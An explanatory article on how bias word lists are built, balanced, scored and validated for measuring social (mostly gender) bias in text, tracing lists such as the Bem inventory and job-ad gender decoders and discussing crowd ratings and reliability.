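# Word lists as measures of social bias in text: how they are built, balanced, scored and checked

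## What a bias word list is and what its score claims

A bias lexicon, or bias word list, is a list of words that each stand for a social group or for a trait that people associate with one. A program counts how often the listed words occur in a text, and a formula turns the counts into a score for how biased the text is. The text can be newspaper articles, job advertisements, the training data of a language model, or stories that a language model has written. Most lists are in English and deal with gender, usually with women and men as the only two groups. Others deal with race, religion or age. Researchers call each of these dimensions an axis.

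Counting words is crude, but it is simple and anyone can check the result. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021), which reviewed 304 papers, gives these as the reasons the method is so common. More complicated methods need word lists too. According to *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), every method of measuring bias in this field starts from a seed set, which is a set of words that stands for a group or a stereotype.

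### What counts as social bias

Researchers do not agree on a definition of social bias. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that come from historical and structural differences in power. The survey includes both representational harms, such as stereotypes and derogatory language, and allocational harms, where one group gets fewer resources or opportunities. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses the same division. In *Bipol* (2023), Alkhaled, Adewumi and Sabry present a bias score of that name and define social bias as a prejudice for or against a person or group that people deem unfair. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark better known as HELM, defines bias much more broadly, as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice".

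A program can count an asymmetry but not unfairness or historical power, so a study that defines bias in those terms and measures it with a word list has to argue that the asymmetry is evidence of them. A history of a Benedictine monastery, for example, will mention men far more often than women, but few people would call it prejudiced for that reason. Many studies skip this argument. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) complain in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that much of the literature never defines bias explicitly. Word counts also bear only on representational harms, so a count of pronouns in job references does not show who got the job.

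### Group terms and attribute terms

A group term, such as "she", "father" or "Hindu", refers by definition to members of a group. An attribute term, such as "ambitious", "gentle" or "nurse", names a trait, role or judgement that people may link with a group, though the word's meaning doesn't specify the group. The invented passage below contains both kinds.

> My mother and my father both taught at the village school. She was gentle and cheerful. He was ambitious, and he was gentle with the dog.

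Suppose a list links "gentle" and "cheerful" with women and "ambitious" with men. A researcher can then ask several things about the passage:

- How often does it mention each group? Men three times ("father", "he", "he") and women twice ("mother", "she").
- Which traits does it name? Three words linked with women ("gentle" twice, "cheerful" once) and one linked with men. The program does not have to work out who is gentle, so this question also suits texts that mention no group at all, as most job advertisements do.
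- Which traits go with which group? The mother is gentle and cheerful, the father ambitious and gentle.

The same three sentences lean towards men when we count mentions and towards women when we count traits. Only the answer to the last question shows that all the ambition is attributed to the man.

That question is also the hardest to automate. The usual shortcut is co-occurrence, which treats two words as connected if they appear near each other, for example within ten words or in the same sentence. The choice of distance can change the answer. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, assign a three-sentence stretch to a group only if it contains a word from that group's list and none from any other group's. The passage above mentions both parents, so this rule assigns it to no group. A program that goes sentence by sentence assigns "cheerful" to the mother,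 "ambitious" to the father and "gentle" once to each.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports how often a model mentions each group separately from which traits it attaches to that group. In the paper's worked example, a model writes four sentences containing a total of five male terms and two female terms, and these counts are used for the first result. The word "mathematician" shares a sentence with male terms three times and with a female term once, and the second result uses those counts instead.

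Some lists mix words that refer to women or men with other words. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) prints a list that includes "actress", "aunt" and "woman" but also verbs such as "cook", "cry" and "gossip", and even "be" and "have". If a program counted all of these together, a high total could mean that a story mentions many women, describes a lot of crying or contains many verbs. Görge and colleagues object to "nurse" on lists that are supposed to represent women, and to the pair "cow" and "bull" on lists for gender, since neither word refers to people. The lists in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) come closer to measuring who gets mentioned. They contain 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 gender-neutral terms, including pronouns, family words and titles.

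### Text, author or model

A word-list score describes a text. Researchers often want to learn about the person or model that produced the text, but inferring this from the score requires further assumptions.

In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) treat gender-stereotyped language in the written opinions of US appeals-court judges as a sign of each judge's attitudes. An earlier draft, *Stereotypes in High Stake Decisions* (Ornaghi, Ash and Chen, 2019), explains that they use text because attitudes affect decisions but are hard to measure in people in such posts, and because judges write a great deal. But writing also reflects things other than attitude. A judge with many divorce cases will write about wives and homes regardless of what he or she thinks of women. Stańczak and Augenstein describe a more general problem called reporting bias, in which how often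 people write about something may not match how often it happens or how often they believe it happens. The text alone therefore could not establish the judges' attitudes, so Ash and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with their votes.

Language models involve at least two texts that need to be kept separate, the one the model learned from and the one it generates. Görge and colleagues distinguish data bias from model bias, and Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, studies bias in human language and bias in models as separate subjects. Bommasani and Liang found that the internal word representations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, showed more gender bias than its training data, while the text it generated showed slightly less. A low score for a model's output is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

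A model's output also depends on the request. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking 16 models for bedtime stories in matched pairs, one for a daughter and one for a son, with the same narrator and country of origin. They kept 62,873 stories. Any systematic difference between the daughter and son stories has to come from the change of recipient, so it is a finding about the models and not just about these stories.

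### The reference point

A text might mention men three times and women twice. To turn those counts into a bias score, someone has to decide what they should have been.

Bommasani and Liang put this into their definition. Social bias, for them, is the distance between the associations in a text and a set of reference associations. Their procedure measures how strongly a concept goes with each group, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and compares these with the reference shares. Take an invented set of 100 articles about nurses, where the nurse is a woman in 90 and a man in 10. Adding up the gaps between observed and expected shares gives:

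| Reference | Expected share of women | Expected share of men | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal mention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of the population (say 51% women) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Share of the profession (say 90% women) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The articles are strongly biased or not biased at all, depending on the row. With two groups and equal mention as the reference, the score equals the normalised difference, the gap between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.80.

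A researcher cannot decide which row to use by counting. Equal mention is an ideal. Using the share of the profession makes the present world the standard, so a text that accurately reproduces an unequal labour market gets a perfect score. If the aim is to see what training added, the reference can be the model's training data. Bommasani and Liang note that a translation model that exactly copies the patterns of its training data is unbiased relative to those data but may be biased relative to society. A score also doesn't show why a word leans one way. They found that "librarian" leans male in English Wikipedia, although the American stereotype of a librarian is a woman. They think this is justifiable, because the librarians Wikipedia covers are mostly heads of important libraries, and men held most of those posts in the past.

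Equal mention is a common default. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses it but allows other standards. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes the same counts, compares them with a reference distribution, such as equal shares. The available data also affect the choice of fairness standard. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares the gender balance of one dataset with population figures, but it compares age, ability and body type with equal shares because reliable statistics were lacking.

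A different reference is equal description, which requires that each group get the same traits at the same rate, however often the text mentions it. The monastery chronicle fails equal mention, but it could pass this test if it calls nuns learned as often, per mention, as it does monks. Muthukumarana and colleagues explicitly apply a version of this. They argue that if a request leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the story. They found that words for agency (roughly, assertiveness and achievement) rose from 32.14 per 1,000 in stories for daughters to 34.88 in stories for sons, while words for communion (warmth and care for others) fell from 49.33 to 46.00.

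Communion words outnumber agency words even in the sons' stories, so using an even split as the reference would label both sets of stories feminine. An even split is a poor reference because the two lists do not cover their subjects equally well, but the counts alone do not rule it out. The study distinguishes a difference between the stories, a difference that matches a stereotype, and a real narrowing of what children are offered. It uses word counts as evidence for only the first two. Both kinds of words appear in more than 98% of stories for sons and for daughters.

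### Two meanings of "subjective"

Alkhaled and colleagues include "love", "old", "favorite" and "significant" in their list of words for women, but call them highly subjective, meaning that the group they belong to is open to dispute. Most readers would probably say that "old" does not belong on a list of female words, but it still counts toward the female total. In the texts that one of their classifiers had marked as biased, "old" occurred 656 times and "woman" only 407 times, so "old" added more to that total.

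Linguists use the word differently. Their "subjectivity lexicons" list words that express an opinion or a feeling, such as "wonderful" or "awful", which are more clearly called "evaluative words". Whether a word is disputed is independent of whether it is evaluative. "Old" is a disputed female term but often a plain statement of fact, "wonderful" is evaluative without pointing to any group, "love" is both disputed and evaluative, and "mother" is neither.

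Stańczak and Augenstein separate lists of positive and negative words from lists that record how feminine or masculine people find a word. They warn that lists of positive and negative words pick up only hostile bias, so they can miss bias expressed as praise. "Attractive" is a compliment, for example, but it can still count against women if it takes the place of "professional".

### Reliability and validity

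A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when someone changes an arbitrary choice, such as the exact words on the list. It is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose two teams write separate lists of female words, and both lists rank the same ten newspapers in the same order. This agreement is evidence that the score is reliable. But if the ranking follows the number of fashion pages in each paper, the score is not a valid measure of prejudice.

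Showing that a bias measure is valid takes more than one test, and Bommasani and Liang borrow six kinds from the social sciences. One checks whether the measure agrees with other credible measures of the same thing, and another checks whether it predicts related facts, such as who works in which occupation. They did not consider any earlier bias measure credible enough to compare with, so they used human judgements of the same text instead.

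### From trait inventories to language models

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "nurse" may end up closer to "she" than to "he" even if a given sentence contains neither. Researchers can then measure distances between words instead of counting them.

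Such word lists predate the software that now scores text with them. Bem (1974), in *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny*, listed 20 masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral personality traits for a questionnaire in which people rated themselves. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, looked for similar words in more than 4,000 advertisements. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs of female and male words to find a direction in embeddings that corresponds to gender. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as arts and science terms, are to two others, such as female and male terms. Researchers have since turned to text written by language models, but they still use older lists. Muthukumarana and colleagues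 (2026), for example, scored their bedtime stories with the career and family words from WEAT.

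## Taking words from earlier work or choosing them by hand

Researchers who need a word list usually take at least some of the words from somewhere else. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and tried to find out where each paper had got its words. Not every paper explained this. Where they could tell, they counted the following sources:

| Source of the words | Papers (out of 18) |
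| --- | --- |
| The texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on measuring bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The authors' own choice | 5 |
| Dictionaries and other ready-made word resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Population records | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 18 because a paper can draw on several sources. Authors often prune lists by hand, whatever the source, so personal judgement plays a larger part than the figure of 5 suggests.

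Researchers most often copy the lists from the early embedding papers by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) and Caliskan and colleagues (2017). A widely copied list has at least been used on many kinds of text, but a word that is common and unambiguous in one collection can be rare or mean something else in another. Lists from psychology often come with evidence that they are valid, which is a good reason to borrow them. However, that evidence applies to the use the psychologists intended, which can be very different from counting words in a text, as the history of one popular list of gendered words shows.

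### From a personality questionnaire to job-advertisement checkers

The list goes back partly to the Bem Sex-Role Inventory of 1974. Bem and several students wrote down about 200 personality traits that seemed to them positive and either masculine or feminine in tone. They asked 100 Stanford undergraduates, half of them women, to rate how desirable each trait was in American society on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student rated the traits either for a man or for a woman. A trait qualified as masculine only if both male and female judges rated it significantly more desirable for a man in each of two separate rounds. Feminine traits had to meet the same test in reverse. Bem picked 20 masculine and 20 feminine traits from those that qualified.

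Bem's list records what some Californian students in the early 1970s thought their society wanted from men and women. It doesn't show which traits men and women have, or which words people use about them. The list suited Bem's purpose, which was to find out how closely people's descriptions of themselves matched society's standards.

Gaucher and colleagues needed a list to find masculine and feminine wording in job advertisements. They combined the inventory with words from four other psychology publications to make a list of 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. About three quarters of the inventory's 40 gendered traits have a recognisable counterpart in their list. The missing traits include "shy", "gullible" and phrases such as "willing to take a stand", which a program that looks up single words would not find.

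The inventory was meant to hold desirable traits, but the new entries in the 2011 list include "greedy", "hostil\*", "nag" and "whin\*" (the asterisk stands for any ending), which presumably describe undesirable ones. These words reflect stereotypes of how men and women behave, while "compassionate" also reflects a standard for how women should behave. A total over the whole list mixes the two kinds of word.

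Applying the words to advertisements also meant assuming that the students' judgements still held decades later in Canada, and that a word keeps its meaning when it no longer describes a person. "Competitive" is a personality trait in the inventory, but in an advertisement it often describes the salary.

There is some evidence that the masculine half of the list works anyway. In 493 online advertisements, Gaucher and colleagues found that masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated ones. In a second sample, of 3,640 advertisements for student placements, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91%. The share of feminine words did not differ reliably between the two kinds of job in either sample. Part of the difference in masculine words may come from the work itself, since engineers do have to analyse things.

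The list then became software. Kat Matfield, who worked for a London events company, built a free website called Gender Decoder in a weekend, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Decoding Gender*. The user pastes in an advertisement, and the program splits it into words and compares them with the list. The version of the list in the University of Oregon's *What is Gender Decoder for Job Ads?* (2019), a two-page handout, differs from the one in the 2011 study. It has seven more masculine entries ("battle", "champion", "defend", "driven", "fearless", "fight" and "unreasonab") and six more feminine ones ("agree", "collab", "enthusias", "feel", "inclusive" and "share", which also has a second form, "sharin"). The words "masculine" and "feminine" themselves are gone. A few entries show the changes at each step:

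| Questionnaire, 1974 | Word list, 2011 | Gender Decoder, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| competitive | compet\* | compet |
| childlike; loves children | child\* | child |
| defends own beliefs | – | defend |
| shy | – | – |
| – | nag | nag |
| – | implusive (a misprint) | impulsive |
| – | – | inclusive |

Some of the additions are plausible. For example, "collaborate" appears in the feminine versions of the invented advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues later showed to readers. But none of the 13 additions is on their printed list. *Gender Decoder for tech job ads*, a remake of Matfield's site, nevertheless presents the whole expanded list as the words that the 2011 research considered gender-coded. An employer who reads on the site that "inclusive" is a feminine word will assume that a journal article supports this.

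Université de Sherbrooke's *Sample Gendered Words*, a handout that also cites the 2011 study, shortens the list by omitting "nag", "whin\*", "greedy", "reckless" and "child\*". These omissions happen to bring it closer to the 1974 idea of desirable traits.

The scoring has also changed. Gaucher and colleagues calculated the percentage of an advertisement's words on each list. *Gender Decoder*, a checker from the recruitment company Compono, subtracts one list's count from the other's and labels a gap of one or two words a subtle lean, three to five "coded" and six or more "strongly coded". The score ignores length, so a long advertisement can reach a gap of six much more easily than a short one. *Gender Bias Decoder*, from the job board NIJobs, suggests replacements only for masculine words, on the grounds that feminine words do not put applicants off in the same way.

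HireDiverse's *Inclusive Job Ad Language Checker* takes its design from Matfield's site and its research from the 2011 study, so employers who use it still rely partly on what those 100 students thought.

### What a word stem catches

Most entries on the 2011 list are stems. The entry "compet\*" matches any word that starts with those letters, which saves the researcher from listing "compete", "competitive" and "competition" separately. But it also matches "competent" and "competencies", which have little to do with rivalry. Similarly, "tender\*" matches an invitation to submit tenders, "yield\*" matches the yield on a bond, and "lead\*" matches lead pipes.

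Errors like these would matter less if they affected both kinds of job equally, but there is no reason to expect that. Of the 262 advertisements for female-dominated jobs in the first sample of Gaucher and colleagues, 50 were for early childhood educators. "Child\*" matches "childhood", so the job title alone counts as feminine wording. Similarly, "analy\*" matches "analyst", so that title counts as masculine wording. "Respon\*" matches "responsibilities", a standard heading in advertisements for every sort of job.

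A single stray match can make a difference because the percentages are so small. In a 200-word advertisement, one match adds half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.27-point gap in masculine wording between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs in that sample. Averaging over hundreds of advertisements evens out some of this noise, but a checker scores one advertisement at a time.

Copying a list can make the problem worse. On the 2011 list, "kind" has no asterisk, so it matches only the whole word. The University of Oregon handout prints all entries without asterisks, so readers cannot tell whole words from stems. If a programmer treats every entry as a stem, "kind" also matches "kindergarten". *Gender Decoder for tech job ads* replaces the entries "share" and "sharin" with "shar", which also begins "sharp".

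Before counting anything, the researcher can print every word that each stem matches in the texts, most frequent first, and remove the unwanted ones. It is then safer to store the remaining words than the stem, because the stem will match different unwanted words in the next collection of texts. This check does not catch listed words used in another sense, such as "kind" in "this kind of work" or "competitive" in "competitive salary". To find those, the researcher has to read the surrounding sentence.

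### Choosing the words by hand

Someone who draws up a new list has to start by defining what it stands for. "Female words" is too vague, because it could mean words that refer to women by definition, words for female bodies, words for jobs that mostly women do, or words for traits that people expect of women. The rule "nouns and pronouns that by definition refer to a girl or woman" includes "actress" and excludes "nurse", "gentle" and "uterus", although lists of gender terms often include "uterus".

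Bolukbasi and colleagues published a list of 218 gender-specific words in 2016. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) extended it to 685 words, adding some from the film reviews they studied and some from other sources. Reading the texts helps because reviewers use words like "hubby", "mommy" and "dude", which a researcher might not think of.

Drafting the list in pairs, with a male word for every female one, helps keep one group's total from being higher just because the list has more words for it. Even in a pair that looks right, one word can be much more common than the other or be used in a different sense. A list by Zhao and colleagues (2018), which Antoniak and Mimno reprint in part, pairs "governesses" with "governors" and "menopause" with "andropause". In American news, "governors" will be far more common than "governesses", and the extra male mentions will be about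 state politics.

Jentzsch and Turan could not avoid pairing. They were studying classifiers built on BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt to sort texts. They made a male and a female version of each review by swapping every listed word for its counterpart, and checked whether the classifier rated one version more favourably. That forced them to decide what to do with awkward words:

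- "Lady" can pair with "gentleman" or with "lord". They took the more likely match or chose at random.
- "Guy" and "feminism" have no natural counterpart. They settled for "gal" and the rare word "masculism".
- "Manageress" exists, but people also say "she is a manager". They swapped such words in one direction only, from the female form to the general one.
- "Miss" is a title and also a verb. They went by the more frequent meaning, or left the word out if that was unclear.

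They also dropped the animal words among the 218, such as "stud" and "lion".

For counting, the decision about "manageress" means that "manager" stays off the male list, because otherwise every mention of a female manager as a "manager" would add to the male total. Jentzsch and Turan did not succeed in excluding all such words. Their list contains "mayor", "sculptor" and "ambassador", which people now use for women as well.

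Rules about meaning are just as hard to follow consistently. "Count" is on the list, presumably as the male form of "countess", and it occurs 932 times in the reviews, more often than "herself" (878). Some of these will be the title, as in Count Dracula, but many must be the ordinary verb or noun. The researchers had converted all the reviews to lower case, which removed capitalization, the only clue a simple program could have used to tell the title from the other uses.

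It also makes sense to sort a draft list by frequency and debate the most common words first. Of the 685 words, 221 never occurred in the reviews and another 183 occurred fewer than ten times, while five pronouns ("he", "his", "her", "she" and "him") accounted for roughly half of all matches. Adding rare words makes a list look thorough but hardly changes the total. A common ambiguous word, such as "count" or "giant" (725 matches), can add more matches than dozens of carefully chosen rare ones.

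A second person should then code the list. Antoniak and Mimno point out that hand-picked words can be very precise, but the method depends on authors correcting for their own social biases, which is difficult to do alone. The second coder gets the definition and the words in random order, preferably with some rejected words mixed in, but doesn't see the first person's labels. They assign each word to a group or to none. If the two people disagree about "diva" or "witch", the definition probably needs another sentence. Two people from the same background may share the same blind spots, which is one argument for asking a crowd.

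Dictionaries can also help check group terms. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) describes a program that works out a word's gender by combining labels from Merriam-Webster, WordNet and Dictionary.com. It was right for 87% of the words on a list adapted from earlier research and for 84% in a sample of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. That is accurate enough to flag words for review, but not to decide their gender. The method doesn't work for attribute terms such as "ambitious", because dictionaries don't define them as male or female.

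### Names, occupations and ready-made lexicons

Researchers can take words from government records instead of inventing their own. The US census and the Social Security Administration supply names, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics supplies occupations along with the share of women in each. Even names from official records are often poor markers of a group. Garg and colleagues (2018) used one list of 20 surnames for Black Americans and another for white Americans. The lists, which Antoniak and Mimno reprint, share 19 names and differ only in "Howard" and "Nelson", so any difference measured between them comes from those two names. Garg and colleagues noted that the available census data could not separate some racial groups.

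Distinctive first names avoid the overlap but miss people in the group who have more common names. Caliskan and colleagues' list of African American names includes "Tyrone", "Latoya" and "Lakisha" but not more common names, so an article about two Black scientists called James and Mary would count as mentioning no Black people.

First names have a similar problem with gender. As Stańczak and Augenstein note, "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and many Chinese and Turkish first names are gender-neutral. Name lists from Western countries often fail elsewhere, and they leave out people who are neither men nor women.

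Occupation lists reflect the labour market of one country in one year. Gaucher and colleagues used American figures to decide which jobs were male-dominated, although their advertisements came from Canadian websites. The difference can hardly matter for plumbers (1% women) and registered nurses (90%), but it might for jobs with a more even split between men and women. Using jobs like "nurse" as group terms is a more serious mistake, because an article about male nurses will then count as an article about women.

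Researchers can also take words from ready-made lexicons, which are usually far longer than lists written by hand. Stańczak and Augenstein list eight that are popular in research on gender. Four rate how feminine or masculine a word is and contain between 300 and 10,000 words each. The other four cover emotion, pleasantness, power and similar qualities, and contain between 2,155 and 20,000 words each.

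Each lexicon reflects its source. The one with 10,000 words is based on film scripts and gives "bride" a score of 0.84 on a scale from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). Another comes from social media. A researcher who applies either to court opinions assumes that judges use words the way screenwriters or social media users do. Each lexicon also gives a word the same score in every context and has no scores for words it lacks. All eight are in English.

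The same caution applies to lists of evaluative words. One popular list of positive and negative words comes from Hu and Liu's 2004 research on customer reviews. The word "cheap" may be praise in a review of a toaster, but it is an insult when it describes a person. Such lists also miss bias that takes the form of praise, though ratings of power and activity can catch some of it. For example, a story that calls a girl sweet and obedient praises her but portrays her as having very little power.

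### Faulty lists and the records that would expose them

Some published lists contain words that partly produce the result the researcher is looking for. Antoniak and Mimno found "mom" and "mum" in a set for domestic work from a 2016 text-analysis tool by Fast and colleagues. If a researcher uses this set to test whether a text associates women with housework, every "mom" counts as both a word for women and a word for housework, even in a sentence about a mother's work at a law firm. The set also includes "nanny" and "housekeeper", along with "laundry" and "vacuum".

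The tool's set for ugliness includes "fat", "chubby", "wrinkled", "bald" and "crippled". A plain description of an old or disabled person would therefore score as a description of ugliness, whatever the writer thought of the person's looks. This prejudice comes from the list itself. Antoniak and Mimno accept including a word like "fat" if the researcher does so deliberately, to study this stereotype.

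Caliskan and colleagues' list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", along with "divorce", "jail" and "poverty". The list comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure. For that test, it is enough that everyone finds cancer unpleasant, but in a newspaper cancer is also a topic. A run of articles on breast cancer would link women with unpleasantness even if the articles contained nothing unkind about them. A researcher can spot the problem with "mom" from the list alone, but has to read the texts as well to spot the problem with "cancer".

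Readers can catch such errors only if they can see the list, which is often not possible. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one of the papers, and for several others they could not work out which words each experiment used. Some lists existed only in code, and more than one project had published versions that contradicted each other.

They ask researchers to publish every list in full, outside the code, with a label that ties it to the experiments that used it. Researchers should define the concept, trace where the words came from and explain why they chose them. They should also check how common the words are in the texts and their parts of speech, and compare the results with those from a different list for the same concept. If a list contains slurs, adding a warning is better than hiding the list.

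A table with one line per word can record where each word came from and why it was chosen. In a study like that of Jentzsch and Turan, the line for "lady" could give its category (female), its source (the 2016 list), its pair ("gentleman", chosen over "lord" as the likelier match), its number of occurrences (1,948) and whether a second coder agreed (yes). If the job-advertisement checkers had kept such a table, it would show different sources for "inclusive" and "compassion".

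## Asking a crowd which words are gendered

Researchers can ask many people to rate a word and use the average instead of relying on their own judgement. Bem did this in the early 1970s with 100 students. Psychologists still recruit students, while computer scientists often hire crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

### Three questions that sound alike

There are several ways to ask people whether a word is feminine, and they produce different lists:

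- Does the word refer mostly to women? For *The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian*, people estimated the proportion of men and women among those whom each of 160 Russian nouns refers to. If the noun is an occupation, official statistics can show whether they are right.
- Is the word stereotypical of women? Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, asked this about nouns such as "lullaby" and "hammer", which don't refer to people at all.
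- Does the word feel feminine? Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, asked how strongly a word's meaning goes with male or female behaviour.

Crowd workers' answers can differ with the question they are asked. In *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) asked workers to rate short phrases for everyday actions from typically feminine (−2) to typically masculine (2). "Want woman" scored 2.00, the maximum, and "see pretty girl" scored 1.60. Both phrases mention women, so raters asked whom the words refer to would have put them on the female side. These raters were presumably thinking of who does the wanting and the seeing.

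Stereotypes also differ from actual use. Herdağdelen and Baroni estimated the gender of each action from text, using the first names of Twitter users who mentioned it and the pronouns and names appearing with it on web pages. These estimates correlated at 0.47 with the crowd's ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. So a list of words people consider feminine will share many entries, but far from all, with a list of words people use more for women.

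### From candidate words to a list

The researcher first needs candidate words, preferably common ones from the texts under study. They should include plenty of neutral words, because raters who see only words like "lullaby" and "hammer" may start to see gender in neutral words too. If a word has several meanings, it helps to specify which one. Scott and colleagues presented 379 ambiguous words both alone and with a hint, such as "ball (dance)", showing each version to different people.

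Scott and colleagues had people rate words on a single scale from 1 (very feminine) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very masculine). Jankowiak and colleagues had people rate each noun's femininity and masculinity separately, so that a noun could score high or low on both. In English, the second scale added little because nouns rated more feminine were also rated less masculine, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.91.

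Some raters click through without reading. Scott and colleagues discarded every answer that took less than 0.6 seconds, about 3% of the total, because very fast answers often came in runs of the same number. Their raters could also say they did not know a word. Jankowiak and colleagues removed 30 of their 199 participants for skipping answers or following a fixed pattern. Herdağdelen and Baroni started with 702 phrases and dropped 97 that had fewer than five ratings, then 164 that most raters called meaningless, which left 441.

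Finally, the researcher averages the ratings and decides how far from neutral a word must be to get on the list. Suppose five people rate "gentle" 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on the scale from 1 to 7. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary, is 1.0. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard error, 1.0 / √5 = 0.45. It estimates how much the mean would typically vary if the researcher repeated the survey with new groups of five people.

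With a cut-off of 3.5, "gentle" gets onto the feminine list. But the 95% confidence interval for its mean rating runs from about 1.8 to 4.2, which includes the neutral rating of 4, so the evidence that people see the word as feminine is weak. A word that the whole population finds exactly neutral can get in too. If its ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, five random raters will give it a mean of 3.5 or lower about 13% of the time. Out of 1,000 such words, around 130 would end up on the feminine list by chance, and a matching cut-off of 4.5 would put another 130 on the masculine list. With 33 raters per word, only about two would end up on each list.

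A word whose true mean is at the cut-off of 3.5 will be included about half the time, however many people rate it. Jankowiak and colleagues and the Russian study both found that raters tend to disagree most about words that are neither clearly neutral nor clearly gendered, and the cut-off has to fall among those words. It is therefore worth publishing the mean and standard error of every candidate, including the rejected ones, so that other researchers can try a different cut-off.

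### Picking the most and least feminine of four words

People use rating scales differently. On a seven-point scale, one person may never choose 1 or 7, while another uses little else. Best-worst scaling avoids this problem by having raters compare words. Each rater sees four words and picks the most and the least feminine. If someone shown "lullaby", "hammer", "spoon" and "bench" picks "lullaby" as the most feminine and "hammer" as the least, we know how that person would order five of the six possible pairs, all except "spoon" and "bench".

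In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to use comparisons to measure gender bias, though they compared whole statements instead of words. They arranged 1,000 statements, most of them written by the language model GPT-3.5, into 2,000 sets of four, so that each statement appeared in eight sets. Two or three people picked the most and the least biased statement in each set, giving each statement between 16 and 24 judgements.

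An item's score is the share of times raters picked it as the most biased (or feminine) minus the share of times they picked it as the least. If raters see "gentle" 24 times and pick it as the most feminine 12 times and as the least feminine three times, its score is 12/24 − 3/24 = 0.375. The method also scales to large vocabularies. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reports that 1,020 crowd workers judged nearly 20,000 English terms this way for a 2018 lexicon of how positive or negative the terms are.

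The method only ranks words, which is a drawback for a bias lexicon. A rater who sees "bench", "spoon", "elbow" and "envelope" still has to call one of them the most feminine. A score of 0 means a word is about average for the words in the study, and that average may not be neutral. If most of the candidates were feminine, "spoon" would be rated less feminine than most of them and get a masculine score. To set a cut-off, the researcher also needs some words whose position on an ordinary scale is already known.

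Hada and colleagues measured the split-half reliability of their scores. They randomly divided the judgements of each set into two halves, scored all the statements separately from each half, and correlated the scores from the two halves. The average correlation over 100 random splits was 0.86. The same procedure works for ordinary ratings. Splitting the judgements slightly understates the reliability of the final scores, because those use all the judgements.

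But both halves come from the same group of people. All 20 raters in this study were from India, had university degrees and came from within Microsoft Research India. The figure of 0.86 suggests that similar people would rank the statements similarly, but it is no evidence that Scottish students or American crowd workers would rank them the same way.

### Published ratings and how well raters agree

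Researchers can also use existing ratings. Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024) published a very large set for Dutch, and *SocioLex-CZ*, by Preininger, Brand and colleagues, includes gender in its ratings of 2,999 Czech words. The table compares the Dutch set with three for English.

| Study | Items | Raters | Reliability or agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott and colleagues | 5,553 English words | about 33 per word | correlation of 0.96 with an earlier set |
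| Jankowiak and colleagues | 240 English nouns | 169 in total | 0.94 (femininity), 0.93 (masculinity) |
| Herdağdelen and Baroni | 441 English phrases | at least 5 per phrase | a rater matched the majority 44% of the time |
| Vankrunkelsven and colleagues | 24,037 Dutch words | 10 women and 10 men per word | high |

The 44% looks terrible next to the 0.96, though guessing among the six possible answers would have given only 17%. The main reason for the gap is that the 44% describes individual raters and the other figures describe averages. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r, then the averages of two groups of k people have a correlation of

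kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between individuals' ratings is only 0.3, the average ratings of two groups of five people have a correlation of 0.68, and those of two groups of 33 people have a correlation of 0.93. A list can therefore be very stable even though people often disagree about the words on it, so high reliability is evidence that the researcher asked enough people, not that they agreed.

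The choice of words matters too. Jankowiak and colleagues used nouns they had already sorted into feminine, masculine and neutral, so their raters saw many clear cases, while Herdağdelen and Baroni drew their phrases at random and got many that were hard to classify.

Word lists built from the ratings of Scott and colleagues may also measure pleasantness. Raters tended to find pleasant words more feminine (a correlation of 0.42), so a feminine list will probably contain more cheerful words than a masculine one. A happy story would then score as feminine even if it were about two brothers. The same data include a pleasantness rating for every word, so researchers can choose two lists that are equally pleasant.

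### When the crowd supplies the stereotypes

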